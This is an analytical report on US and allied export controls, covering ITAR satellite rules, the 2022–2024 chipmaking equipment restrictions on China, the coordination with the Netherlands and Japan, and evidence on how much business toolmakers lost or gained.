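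The United States had also raised its threshold to 190,000 Mtops before the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement did. Their threshold was still 28,000 Mtops, so their companies needed licences to sell some computers that American companies could sell without one. State Department officials worried that this would make it harder to reach agreement on other controls. The other members later adopted the 190,000 Mtops threshold, and in December 2005 they approved a different measure of computer performance.

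### Communications satellites on the munitions list

Control of satellite exports had moved back and forth between the Commerce Department and the State Department, which licenses weapons under stricter rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). By 1996 commercial communications satellites were under Commerce. In 1998, allegations emerged that the American companies Loral and Hughes might have passed technology to China when they launched satellites on Chinese rockets. Congress responded by returning the satellites to the State Department's munitions list from 15 March 1999, although other supplier countries did not treat them as weapons.

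Because the munitions rules have no de minimis threshold, the move meant that a European satellite with a single controlled American part needed American permission for export. An industry group, the Space Enterprise Council, complained in SpaceNews that companies now needed licences for insurance briefings and even for discussions with their own foreign employees. It warned that the process could add several months to an order, which could lead to financial penalties or a lost contract.

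Some supporters had expected the change to help American launch companies win back business. Via Satellite (2000), a trade magazine, reported that European satellite manufacturers were already looking for parts suppliers in the European Union. It predicted that smaller American parts makers would suffer most because they depended heavily on exports.

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no American parts that would bring them under the munitions rules. This was an early case of design-out, and its main commercial attraction was access to Chinese rockets and customers. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, built one such satellite, Palapa-D, for the Indonesian company Indosat to launch on a Chinese Long March rocket in 2009. Some suppliers used fewer American parts for reasons unrelated to China. Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite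 equipment, told Via Satellite (*ITAR*, 2008) that it had bought a lot of American material before 1999 but had since cut back because the licensing delays were unacceptable.

### How much business did American satellite makers lose?

The most common estimate compares market shares before and after the change. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* cites an earlier report that put the American share of world satellite manufacturing at 63% in 1996–98 and 41% in 2002–05. The earlier report concluded that ITAR had harmed American competitiveness by encouraging other countries, many of them allies, to develop their own space industries.

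The Space Review, an online magazine, tried to count the lost orders instead. Satellite executives it interviewed estimated that three to six customers outside China had avoided American suppliers since 1999. The magazine added the value of those customers' contracts to lost sales in China and got a total of $2.5–6.0 billion. It noted that Alcatel's market share had risen from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004.

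Both estimates are weak evidence of how much the 1999 change cost. The market-share comparison attributes the whole fall to ITAR, although other things changed at the same time. The Space Review itself mentions a major downturn. This could have lowered the American share if it hit American manufacturers' usual customers hardest, though not simply by reducing everyone's sales. Communications satellites also sell in small numbers, so a few orders can noticeably change a company's share.

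The count of lost orders depends on the judgement of executives who had an interest in looser rules, and American companies might have lost some of those orders anyway. The Chinese losses are difficult to attribute to the 1999 change because Congress had barred satellite exports to China without a presidential waiver since 1990. The cause of Alcatel's growth is also unclear. Its ITAR-free satellites cannot explain any gains before 2002, when it began marketing them, but American licensing delays might.

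New Space Economy, an industry website, reports that the European Space Agency and national agencies also subsidised parts free of American controls. They wanted technological independence, and the American rules gave them another reason to pay for it. The subsidies are therefore partly a rival explanation for the American decline and partly a result of those rules. Judging by the timing and the companies' accounts, American suppliers probably lost some business because of ITAR, but there is no good basis for estimating how much.

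The American government eventually decided that the restriction was unnecessary for most of these satellites. In May 2011, State and Defense officials told Congress that commercial communications satellites could conditionally leave the munitions list without threatening national security, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). In January 2013 Congress restored the president's power to move them, and new rules in 2014 returned most of them to Commerce Department control. The ban on exports to China stayed in place, and a foreign satellite with even one controlled American part still needed an American licence to go there, so European companies that wanted Chinese business still had a reason to avoid American parts.

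### Few suppliers and slow technical change

Supercomputers had few suppliers, and those suppliers cooperated on export controls. The United States and Japan had similar rules, and American manufacturers reported that foreign competitors did not replace their blocked sales in the most sensitive markets. The control weakened anyway because the technology spread through mass production, much of it by American companies. China's Galaxy and India's Param supercomputers used American technology.

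Goodman and colleagues thought governments could still control computers that cost more than $10 million, sold only in the tens and needed the manufacturer's help to install. Communications satellites are also expensive, rare and difficult to hide, so the United States could keep track of its own, but it could not stop a French company from building one without American parts.

A lasting control therefore needs cooperation among suppliers and a product they can track. ASML's EUV machines meet both conditions. AI chips are more like the computers of the 1990s, because companies sell them in large numbers and through resellers.

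The cost of a control is hard to measure from what happens after it is loosened, either. According to GAO, American exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 in the 1995 fiscal year to 3,330 in 1997, after the new rules took effect. The rules probably explain only part of that increase, because exports grew about tenfold to Western Europe, Japan and other close partners, where the old restrictions had mostly been light. Exports to the group that included China and Russia grew about sevenfold, from 25 to 171. Much of the increase probably came from ordinary business computers becoming fast enough to count as high-performance.

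## The American chip rules of October 2022 and the agreement with the Netherlands and Japan

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the machines used to make advanced chips, before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to do the same. The two countries reached an understanding with Washington less than four months later, but the Japanese rules took effect only on 23 July 2023 and the Dutch rules on 1 September. The United States therefore acted alone for nine and a half months, and waited nearly eleven months for a matching rule from the Netherlands, which makes most of the world's lithography machines.

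### From talks to a unilateral rule

*The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) reports that American officials had been discussing equipment controls with the Dutch and Japanese governments since President Biden took office in January 2021. The Dutch government had stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019, but it did not accept that tools for making 16- and 14-nanometre chips, which mostly go into commercial products, were a direct enough threat to restrict. The Japanese government was more sympathetic but had no reason to act unless the Dutch did too.

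BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the American rules by arguing that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that its policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard for exporters to know where a chip would end up. BIS restricted the most capable AI chips as well as chipmaking equipment. It did not need allies to adopt their own rules for the chips, because it applied the foreign direct product rule, which covered chips made anywhere with American tools. Taiwan publicly promised to support enforcement.

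BIS did not apply that rule to Dutch and Japanese machines. Its equipment controls covered eleven types of American tool used only for advanced chips, and all other American equipment bound for plants that made such chips. They also restricted American citizens and companies from supporting those plants. Advanced chips were processors at 16 nanometres or finer, short-term memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or finer, and storage memory (NAND) with at least 128 layers. BIS also restricted American parts that Chinese toolmakers could use to build substitutes. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial. BIS judged applications for plants owned by companies from friendly countries case by case, and soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean firms one-year authorisations.

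The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023. CSIS reported that some officials preferred the word "understanding" to "deal" because the governments had not settled all the details. None of the governments published the terms, but CSIS's sources confirmed that they covered advanced lithography and included a promise not to backfill American sales.

### Why Washington went first

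Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, defended the decision three weeks after the rules came out. In the Center for a New American Security's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he said officials kept hearing that the United States should have "skin in the game", so it had restricted its own companies first as a "down payment". He thought it could do this because no foreign company made the eleven listed tools. ASML or Tokyo Electron might eventually develop them, but he expected an agreement before then. When the interviewer asked why he had not given the talks longer, Estevez replied that the rule was ready and the timing had "just worked out".

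Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of CSIS make the same argument about sharing the cost, and add that a longer negotiation would have let Chinese chipmakers install more American machines, because they expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could. But when the United States acted alone, Chinese chipmakers could still order equipment from the Netherlands and Japan.

The risk of acting alone depended on how soon a competitor could copy the eleven tools. Rasser and Wolf were more worried about this than CSIS was. They thought Tokyo Electron and ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, could produce substitutes within months and that Chinese fabs might have them in 2023. They still supported the timing, partly because Nvidia had just released a much faster AI chip, the H100.

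Willems (2023), in *Combatting the Economic Threat from China*, told a House committee on 7 February 2023 that he favoured strong controls but could not see why the administration had not first coordinated them with its allies. He had been an economic official in the first Trump White House and now advised companies on trade with China. He said American toolmakers had forecast heavy losses, while Dutch and Japanese companies suggested the rules would help their business. His evidence on ASML is weaker, since the company expected a "limited" impact, according to the headline of the article he cites. At least one foreign competitor also expected to lose business. According to Rasser and Wolf, ASM International expected the American rules to reduce its sales in China by 40%.

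Willems also objected that BIS had issued the rules without asking for comments first. Companies with plants in China did not know what they were still allowed to do, and BIS had to issue waivers and clarifications to keep some of the plants running. BIS had said the threat was too urgent to wait for comments.

In *Statement of Richard Ashooh*, Ashooh (2023) made the industry's long-run argument that if foreign suppliers replace American ones, American companies will have less to spend on research and eventually lose their technical lead, while China still gets the equipment. He testified to the committee as a former head of export administration at BIS, but the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) lists him as a vice-president of Lam Research, one of the companies losing orders. He wanted a small group of supplier countries to agree on a standing system for adopting controls together, and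 did not ask for the existing controls to end.

Lam's chief executive estimated that the rules would reduce the company's revenue by $2.0–2.5 billion in 2023, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. China had provided 30% of Lam's revenue in the previous quarter, according to TechNode (2022). Applied Materials forecast a revenue loss of up to $2.5 billion in its 2023 financial year, which it hoped to reduce to $1.5–2.0 billion, partly by obtaining licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials*.

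In *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022), the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and the test-equipment maker Teradyne would together lose between $1.4 billion and $5.2 billion of their $16.2 billion in annual sales to China. The range is wide because it was hard to tell which Chinese plants the rules covered. Lam's own forecast of its losses was higher than Rhodium's upper estimate for the company, $1.7 billion.

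### What each country controlled

Washington had two aims in the negotiations, according to CSIS. It wanted to stop Dutch and Japanese companies from developing replacements for the American tools that China could no longer buy. It also wanted to stop sales to China of advanced lithography machines, which American companies do not make.

The Japanese list served both aims. The International Energy Agency's summary, *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*, lists 23 items, including 11 for deposition and 4 for lithography. The Dutch list, published in the government gazette, Staatscourant, as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), was shorter. It covered immersion lithography, three kinds of deposition tool, and pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the pattern plate in an EUV machine. The deposition items addressed the backfill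 problem, since Rasser and Wolf had expected ASM International to be one of the two companies that would replace American tools.

Both the Dutch and Japanese controls covered sales to other countries as well as China. Japan required licences for every destination, although the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the procedure was simpler for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Kilcrease (2025) points out in *Choking on Export Controls?* that neither the Netherlands nor Japan ever banned its citizens from working in advanced Chinese fabs.

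| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment rules in force | 7 October 2022 | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Listed equipment | 11 types that only American companies made | 23 types: 11 deposition, 4 lithography, 3 etching, 3 cleaning, 1 heat treatment, 1 inspection | Advanced immersion lithography, 3 types of deposition tool, EUV pellicles and the machines that make them |
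| Destinations that need a licence | China | All | All outside the European Union |
| Licence for citizens' work at advanced Chinese fabs | Yes (from 12 October 2022) | No | No |

The Dutch rule defined its lithography machines by two measurements. The first is the smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = K × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a fixed factor that the rule sets at 0.25. ASML's immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their smallest feature is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. This is below the limit of 45 nanometres, so they meet the first condition. Machines that work without water have an aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometres, so they do not meet it. The Wassenaar list had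 the same 45-nanometre limit but set K at 0.35, which gives 50 nanometres for the immersion machines, so it did not control them.

The second measurement is overlay, or how accurately a machine places a new pattern on top of one it has already printed. Multi-patterning depends on good overlay. The Dutch government required an export licence only if the error was 1.50 nanometres or less, so immersion machines with a slightly larger error did not need one. The government extended the requirement to more types of equipment a year later, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).

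Willems had warned in February 2023 that the understanding could prove a "Pyrrhic victory" if the allies left out important parts of the American rules: the restrictions on citizens, the end-use control on all equipment for advanced plants, and the limits on resale through other countries. The allies did leave out the restrictions on citizens, and their rules also continued to differ from the American ones on end-use control. Reuters reported in 2025 that mismatched rules had let foreign toolmakers supply Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not (*US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, ARY News).

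The Dutch government had a better answer on resale. When a member of parliament asked whether the machines could reach China through intermediaries, the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied in writing that a buyer cannot simply reinstall such a large and complex machine elsewhere, and that Dutch staff always have to help set it up, help that itself needs a licence (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Eppink*). The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair had shown that this safeguard works only if the government monitors it.

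### What China bought in the meantime

Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment fell after October 2022, then rose steeply before the allied rules took effect. In the table below, the figures from SEMI (2023), an industry association, are toolmakers' sales, and the rest are trade data. The annual totals come from the Washington think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, in David and Stewart (2024), *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, and *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025). The other trade figures come from Lu (of the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES), *China’s semiconductor equipment purchases slump* (South China Morning Post), *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools* (Tom's Hardware) and the Chinese news service JW Insights.

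| Period | Measure | Amount and change from a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2022 | Exports to China | United States −50%, Netherlands −44%, Japan −16% | Lu |
| January–March 2023 | Toolmakers' sales in China | $5.86 billion, −23% | SEMI |
| January–April 2023 | Chinese imports from the United States | $1.05 billion, nearly −50% | South China Morning Post |
| June–July 2023 | Chinese imports from all countries | $5.0 billion, +70% | Tom's Hardware |
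| July–September 2023 | Chinese imports from all countries | $8.7 billion, +93% | JW Insights |
| 2023 | Chinese imports from all countries | $42.5 billion, a record | David and Stewart |
| 2024 | Chinese imports from all countries | $49.2 billion, +17% | Silverado Policy Accelerator |

The sources' import totals do not all cover the same products. David and Stewart's total, for example, includes some machines for making solar panels. TrendForce's *China’s Chip Equipment Imports Surge 14% to Nearly USD 40 Billion* (2024) gives a lower figure for 2023 and calls it the second highest on record. The sources all show that imports rose in 2023.

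The early figures show no sign that Dutch and Japanese companies quickly replaced American ones, since their exports to China fell in late 2022. One likely reason is that a fab needs machines from several countries, so a plant that cannot get American tools may delay its Dutch and Japanese orders too. The American rules also affected some Dutch companies through their American subsidiaries and employees, as Schreinemacher told parliament that December.

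The rise in mid-2023 looks more like stockpiling. It came just before the allied rules took effect, and most of the June and July imports were from the Netherlands and Japan. Lithography imports rose most. JW Insights reports that they nearly quadrupled in the third quarter and that those from the Netherlands rose more than sixfold. China's share of ASML's sales went from 24% in the second quarter to 46%, or €2.44 billion, in the third, according to TechNode (2023). Backfill cannot explain this, because the United States had no lithography sales of this kind to lose. But the machines could still help Chinese fabs make advanced chips, so the surge was a drawback of announcing the controls at different times.

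Backfill is more plausible for Tokyo Electron, which competes with Applied Materials and Lam in deposition and etching. The House Select Committee found that both Tokyo Electron and ASML substantially increased sales to restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened its rules on American firms (Taipei Times, 2025). Sales to China rose to 30–50% of Japanese toolmakers' revenue during 2023, according to DIGITIMES Asia. But Japan's overall share of Chinese imports fell from 32% to 25% in figures TechNode cites, so Japanese backfill was probably not the main cause of the surge. Customs categories are too broad to show whether anyone replaced the eleven American tools.

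Ordinary growth explains much of the rest. David and Stewart attribute the record imports to China's construction of fabs for chips of 28 nanometres and larger, which the rules mostly left alone. American sales recovered too. China imported $5.9 billion of equipment from the United States in 2023, and if the $1.05 billion for January to April counts the same products, the monthly average for the rest of the year was more than double that of the first four months. The American rules were in force throughout, so most of those machines were probably for older chips. The country figures also understate sales by American companies, which make many of their tools in Singapore and Malaysia. Singapore sent China $6.9 billion of equipment, compared with $7.5 billion from the Netherlands and $11.1 billion from Japan.

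Imports reached another record in 2024, after the allied rules took effect, so stockpiling ahead of those rules was probably not the only cause. Some of the 2024 imports may have been stockpiling against the next round of controls, but two years of growth suggest that Chinese companies were installing most of the machines. The five largest toolmakers' combined sales to China were 66% higher in 2024 than in 2022, which implies sales of about $23 billion in 2022. Lam and Applied Materials may still have lost the billions they forecast, because they measured those losses against what they would have sold without the rules. The losses were in sales to advanced plants, while the growth came mostly from sales to older ones.

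### Why The Hague and Tokyo agreed

The Dutch government had treated chipmaking equipment as a security matter for several years. In December 2020, after the government had stopped licensing EUV machines for China, the cabinet adopted three aims for judging such exports. Schreinemacher listed them in a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022). The aims were to keep Dutch goods out of weapons and other unwanted uses, avoid strategic dependence on other countries, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Controlling the best immersion machines extended this policy to the next most advanced kind of lithography.

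The Dutch trade minister announced the new controls in a second letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister* of 8 March 2023. She gave advances in technology as the main reason but added that talks with international partners had also shown the need for controls. The letter does not acknowledge American influence any more directly than this. Rasser and Wolf had described the Dutch as unconvinced only a month before the January understanding, so the Dutch government's own view of the threat probably does not fully explain the decision.

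Persuasion and pressure are both plausible explanations for the allies' agreement, but the talks were secret, so it is impossible to say which mattered more. Estevez denied negotiating coercively, but he also said that the United States expected its allies to adopt similar controls and would exempt those that did from the foreign direct product rule. An ally that refused could therefore expect the United States to apply its rules to that ally's companies anyway. Kilcrease, a specialist at the Center for a New American Security, credits persistent diplomacy, detailed technical talks and the goodwill that the allies had built up by working together on sanctions against Russia.

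The Netherlands and Japan also needed each other's controls. If only one of them had restricted immersion machines, some Chinese buyers would have turned to the other country's supplier, ASML in the Netherlands or Nikon in Japan. This helps explain why Japan waited for the Netherlands. Neither government could rely on the Wassenaar Arrangement to bind the other, because Russia had a veto there.

The Dutch and Japanese governments expected the controls to cost their companies little. The Dutch government predicted 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year afterwards, and noted that the rule covered only a small part of the affected companies' products. It estimated compliance costs of €20,000–54,000 a year, which included paperwork but not lost sales. DIGITIMES Asia reported that about ten Japanese suppliers needed licences, and thought they had more to lose than their American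 and Dutch competitors because they held larger shares of the Chinese market. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, expected little effect on their earnings. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* reports that he also promised more money for Rapidus, a Japanese company set up to make advanced chips.

Dutch law made agreement easier too. The coalition government had a thin majority, but the minister, Schreinemacher, could impose the licence requirement by regulation, without a vote in parliament. She used Article 9 of the European Union's export control law, which allows a member state to act for public security. CSIS had expected her to use Article 4, which concerns weapons of mass destruction. Under the Article 9 procedure, the Dutch government notified the European Commission and the other member states, which could then adopt the same control.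 Schreinemacher doubted that many would do so soon, because few had companies that made such machines.

The Dutch and Japanese governments tried to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation by not naming China or mentioning an agreement with the United States. Nishimura said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind", and Schreinemacher told parliament that Dutch policy was neutral between countries and that officials would judge each application on its merits. She gave members some information in a confidential annex and declined to discuss other governments' positions in public. Estevez thought some allies liked the United States "to be the bad guy" because this gave them an excuse, as the CoCom list once had for Japan.

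The Chinese government saw the controls as aimed at China. Its ambassador in The Hague told a Dutch newspaper that China "won't just swallow this". It complained to the World Trade Organization about the American rules and opened a cybersecurity review of the American memory maker Micron. In the summer of 2023 it announced export controls on two minerals used to make chips. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) thought these controls might be a response to the Dutch rule. The Netherlands and Japan still went ahead with their own controls.

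## The 2024 rules that exempted allies with matching controls

The 2023 Dutch and Japanese controls were narrower than the American ones, mainly in their coverage of sales to particular companies and technical help from their own citizens. In 2024 BIS issued two rules that treated allies with their own controls more favourably. The first, in September, waived American licence requirements for exports to countries that had adopted an equivalent control on the same item. The second, in December, brought foreign-made chipmaking equipment under American law but exempted exporters in 33 countries from most of its requirements.

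### Waiving licences for matching controls

The September rule covered quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking equipment, industrial 3D printing and the technology for gate-all-around transistors. (In these transistors, used in the newest chips, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side.) Exporters needed a licence to send these items to any country. According to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*, BIS would normally approve exports to a group of mostly allied countries and refuse them to China and Russia. It would judge exports to other countries case by case.

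The waiver was a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing, and Advanced Semiconductor* explains that it let exporters send an item without a licence to or among countries with an equivalent national control. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) describes the result as a new plurilateral control regime.

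Countries qualified item by item, and BIS listed them in a separate chart. A government that controlled quantum computers but not transistor technology would get the waiver only for quantum computers. The countries best placed to qualify had already gone beyond the multilateral lists. According to CSIS's March 2025 survey of allied export control law, Spain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had done so in the previous two years. Japan added gate-all-around technology and scanning electron microscopes to its list in September 2024, and the Dutch government announced controls on quantum, chip and 3D-printing technology in October.

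The governments avoided Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement by each putting similar items on its own national list, but nobody was responsible for keeping the lists consistent. The European Union publishes its members' national lists so that others can copy them, but CSIS found that members consulted each other too little and worked under inconsistent national laws.

The waiver probably gave allies little benefit. American exporters could already expect approval for sales to close partners, so the waiver mainly saved them time and paperwork. It also did not change what ASML and Tokyo Electron could sell to China, which mattered most to those companies.

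### Foreign-made machines and the 33 exempt countries

The December rule did affect those sales. BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying chipmaking equipment produced outside the United States with American technology, or with chips that depended on it. In BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), it added two versions of the foreign direct product rule:

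- The country-wide version covered the tools most essential to advanced chips, for any buyer in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo.
- The entity version covered a wider range of tools and parts, but only for certain organisations on the Entity List.

Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports that BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time. The entity version applied to nine of them and to seven organisations already listed.

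BIS said it exempted the 33 countries because their governments belonged to multilateral export control regimes and had the legal authority to control the most important equipment. The governments did not have to use that authority to gain or keep the exemption. The list in BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* includes Iceland, Latvia and Luxembourg as well as the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. A separate clause in the country-wide version exempted exporters in any other country that had adopted equivalent controls.

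South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list of exempt countries. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes South Korea, Malaysia and Israel as hubs for making chip tools, and notes that the new rules also covered factories there owned by American, Dutch and Japanese companies. A toolmaker from an exempt country could still need an American licence for some exports from its foreign plants.

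BIS's explanation fits Taiwan's absence, because Taiwan is not a member of any of the regimes, but it doesn't fit South Korea's, because South Korea is a member and can add chipmaking equipment to its national list. South Korea was probably left out because it had not adopted controls like the Dutch and Japanese ones, since CSIS thought it might gain an exemption if it did. It still faced milder rules than most of the others. Under the entity version, shipments from South Korea needed an American licence for only one category of tool, and no licence if the South Korean government controlled those tools itself.

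ASML said it expected no direct material effect on its business in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). It kept its forecast that China would provide about a fifth of its sales in 2025, and its shares opened 1.5% higher the next day.

### South Korean memory chips

The December rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need. BIS wanted to slow China's production of its own AI processors, which relied on imported memory. It defined the restricted products by how much data they could move for their size:

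memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

The limit on memory bandwidth density was 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so a 100-square-millimetre stack needed a licence if it could move more than 200 gigabytes a second. BIS said that every high-bandwidth memory stack then in production exceeded the limit. It chose density because chip designers could have got around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks.

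The exemption for 33 countries covered only equipment, so it would not have protected this memory even if South Korea had been on the list. SK Hynix and Samsung now needed American licences to sell it to China from their South Korean factories. Applications to sell to Chinese-owned buyers faced a presumption of denial, but BIS would normally approve sales to plants in China whose owners came from countries it did not consider a concern. BIS also let American and allied companies send less powerful stacks, with a density below 3.3, to certain packaging plants in China if they tracked the memory and got it back. The rule did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, which fell under the existing processor limits.

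An estimate cited by the House Select Committee suggests that the shortage of memory could sharply reduce Huawei's output of its most powerful AI processor. The estimate was 800,000 processors in 2025, made possible by stockpiled memory, and about 300,000 in 2026 if Chinese memory production remained a bottleneck. But the American government thought Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips of any kind in 2025, so the size of the predicted fall is very uncertain.

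### What allied law can control

The table summarises CSIS's comparison of export control powers as they stood in early 2025.

| Power | United States | Netherlands and Germany | Japan | South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add goods beyond the multilateral lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict named buyers | Yes, for broad security and foreign policy reasons | Only through EU sanctions | Only buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Yes, but more narrowly than the United States |
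| Restrict end uses | Weapons of mass destruction and advanced chip production | Weapons of mass destruction, military uses and cyber surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| Restrict services | Weapons of mass destruction, interpreted to include advanced chipmaking | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction, though other laws also protect chip technology |
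| Restrict foreign-made goods | Yes | No real equivalent | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

The Dutch government cannot restrict everything going to one Chinese factory. EU sanctions could do this, but every member state would have to agree to them. Without sanctions, the Dutch government can stop the factory from getting a machine only by putting that type of machine on a list and then refusing the licence. German officials told CSIS that they too would need sanctions to single out one country. The European Union can require its members to license an item, but each government may then approve every application.

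South Korea and Taiwan can control services more than their export laws alone allow. The South Korean government has used an industrial secrets law many times to stop companies from transferring technology to China, even when there was no military connection. Taiwan restricts its citizens and companies from supporting the Chinese chip industry under laws separate from its export controls. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, pointed out that the Dutch and Japanese controls also had no specific restriction on helping China make its own chipmaking equipment.

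Allied governments also chose not to use some of their powers. German law lets the government restrict exports on its own to protect essential security interests, but it was reluctant when American officials asked it in March 2024 to stop Carl Zeiss from shipping optical components to China, according to a Bloomberg report cited by CSIS. Japan required licences for its 23 types of equipment but did not apply a presumption of denial. China bought about half of Japan's chipmaking equipment exports in the first three quarters of 2024, so a stricter policy could have been expensive.

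### Who sold to restricted Chinese companies

In October 2025 the House Select Committee published a breakdown of the five largest toolmakers' sales to China. China accounted for 44% of Tokyo Electron's sales in 2024, 42% of Lam's, 41% of KLA's, and 36% each of ASML's and Applied Materials', according to TrendForce. The committee counted a customer as restricted if it was on the Entity List, a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies, or a Treasury list that bars American investment. Only the Entity List is an export control, so even an American seller needed no licence for some sales to restricted companies. The committee did not allege that any toolmaker had broken the law.

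| Chinese customers in 2024 | Sales by the five toolmakers | Share of their sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | $38 billion | 100% |
| State-owned companies | about $26 billion | 69% |
| Companies already restricted at the time of sale | about $5.0 billion | about 13% |
| of which ASML | $2.98 billion | about 8% |
| of which Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion | about 3% |
| of which Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together | $0.79 billion | about 2% |

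The categories overlap because some restricted companies are state-owned. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' sales to restricted customers fell by 56%, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. Part of the increase came from companies being added to the restricted lists. For example, the memory maker YMTC was added to the Entity List in December 2022, so most of its purchases that year did not count as restricted sales, but its later ones did. The American companies' sales fell even though their figures include the same additions.

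The committee concluded that American controls had put American companies at a disadvantage. The figures support this, but they do not show that allied companies mostly took over American sales. The American companies' annual sales to restricted customers fell by 56%, or about $1.0 billion, to $0.79 billion, while ASML and Tokyo Electron gained at least $2.8 billion. ASML made most of the two companies' 2024 sales to these customers, but, as in 2023, backfill is plausible mainly for Tokyo Electron's smaller share. The American companies may also have missed growth that a comparison with 2022 does not capture.

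The gap between American and allied companies also almost disappears if the count includes customers that the United States restricted later. Companies on a restricted list by February 2025 provided 20% of 2024 worldwide revenue for two of the American toolmakers, and 19% for ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. The committee suggested that Lam had moved sales from restricted customers to others that were taking over their work. Lam's sales to companies already restricted fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. American officials were listing companies too slowly to stop these sales, and matching allied lists would not have fixed that.

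BIS also approved many sales to companies it had listed. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The committee thought these sales were very unlikely to have included advanced equipment.

Dutch list controls ended Chinese orders for ASML's two best immersion models, the 2050i and 2100i. But orders for the older 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and the committee said Chinese chipmakers could use it to make 7-nanometre chips. China bought 70% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2024, up from 26% in 2022.

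All five companies cooperated with the investigation, and the committee took some of their comments into account. It also cited earlier remarks by executives to argue that the companies could do without Chinese growth. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, had said that if China were excluded, "the fabs would be built somewhere else", perhaps after "a temporary hiccup". KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, had said much the same. Both were arguing that worldwide demand for chips would continue, but the companies could still suffer large losses while new factories are being built.

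The committee's leaders also wrote to the Dutch and Japanese ambassadors. They wanted both governments to match American restrictions on named companies. If either government refused, they wanted the United States to apply its own law to equipment from allied countries.

### Did the exemptions buy alignment?

Allied governments kept adding equipment to their control lists during and after 2024. In July 2024 Germany added equipment for inspecting wafers and for dry etching. Officials told CSIS that this was meant to align German controls with American ones. In September the Netherlands began to require licences to export ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines. According to the South China Morning Post, this matched restrictions the United States had imposed on the same machines a year earlier, and the Chinese commerce ministry blamed American coercion. On 15 January 2025 the Dutch government announced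 controls on more measuring and testing equipment and related software, due to take effect on 1 April. Two days later Japan announced plans to add 21 items to its list, including advanced chipmaking equipment. That month it also added 42 organisations to its list of restricted buyers and was planning a separate list for military buyers.

The order of events gives little reason to think that the exemptions persuaded allies to adopt matching controls. Germany acted before either American rule. The Dutch and Japanese changes of September 2024 came in the same month as the licence waiver, and BIS described its rule as consistent with controls that its partners had implemented. The governments had probably coordinated in advance, so the waiver looks more like part of an agreement than the reason for it. The January 2025 changes came weeks after the Netherlands and Japan received their exemptions.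 They may have been part of a private bargain, or the two governments may have wanted to keep the exemptions.

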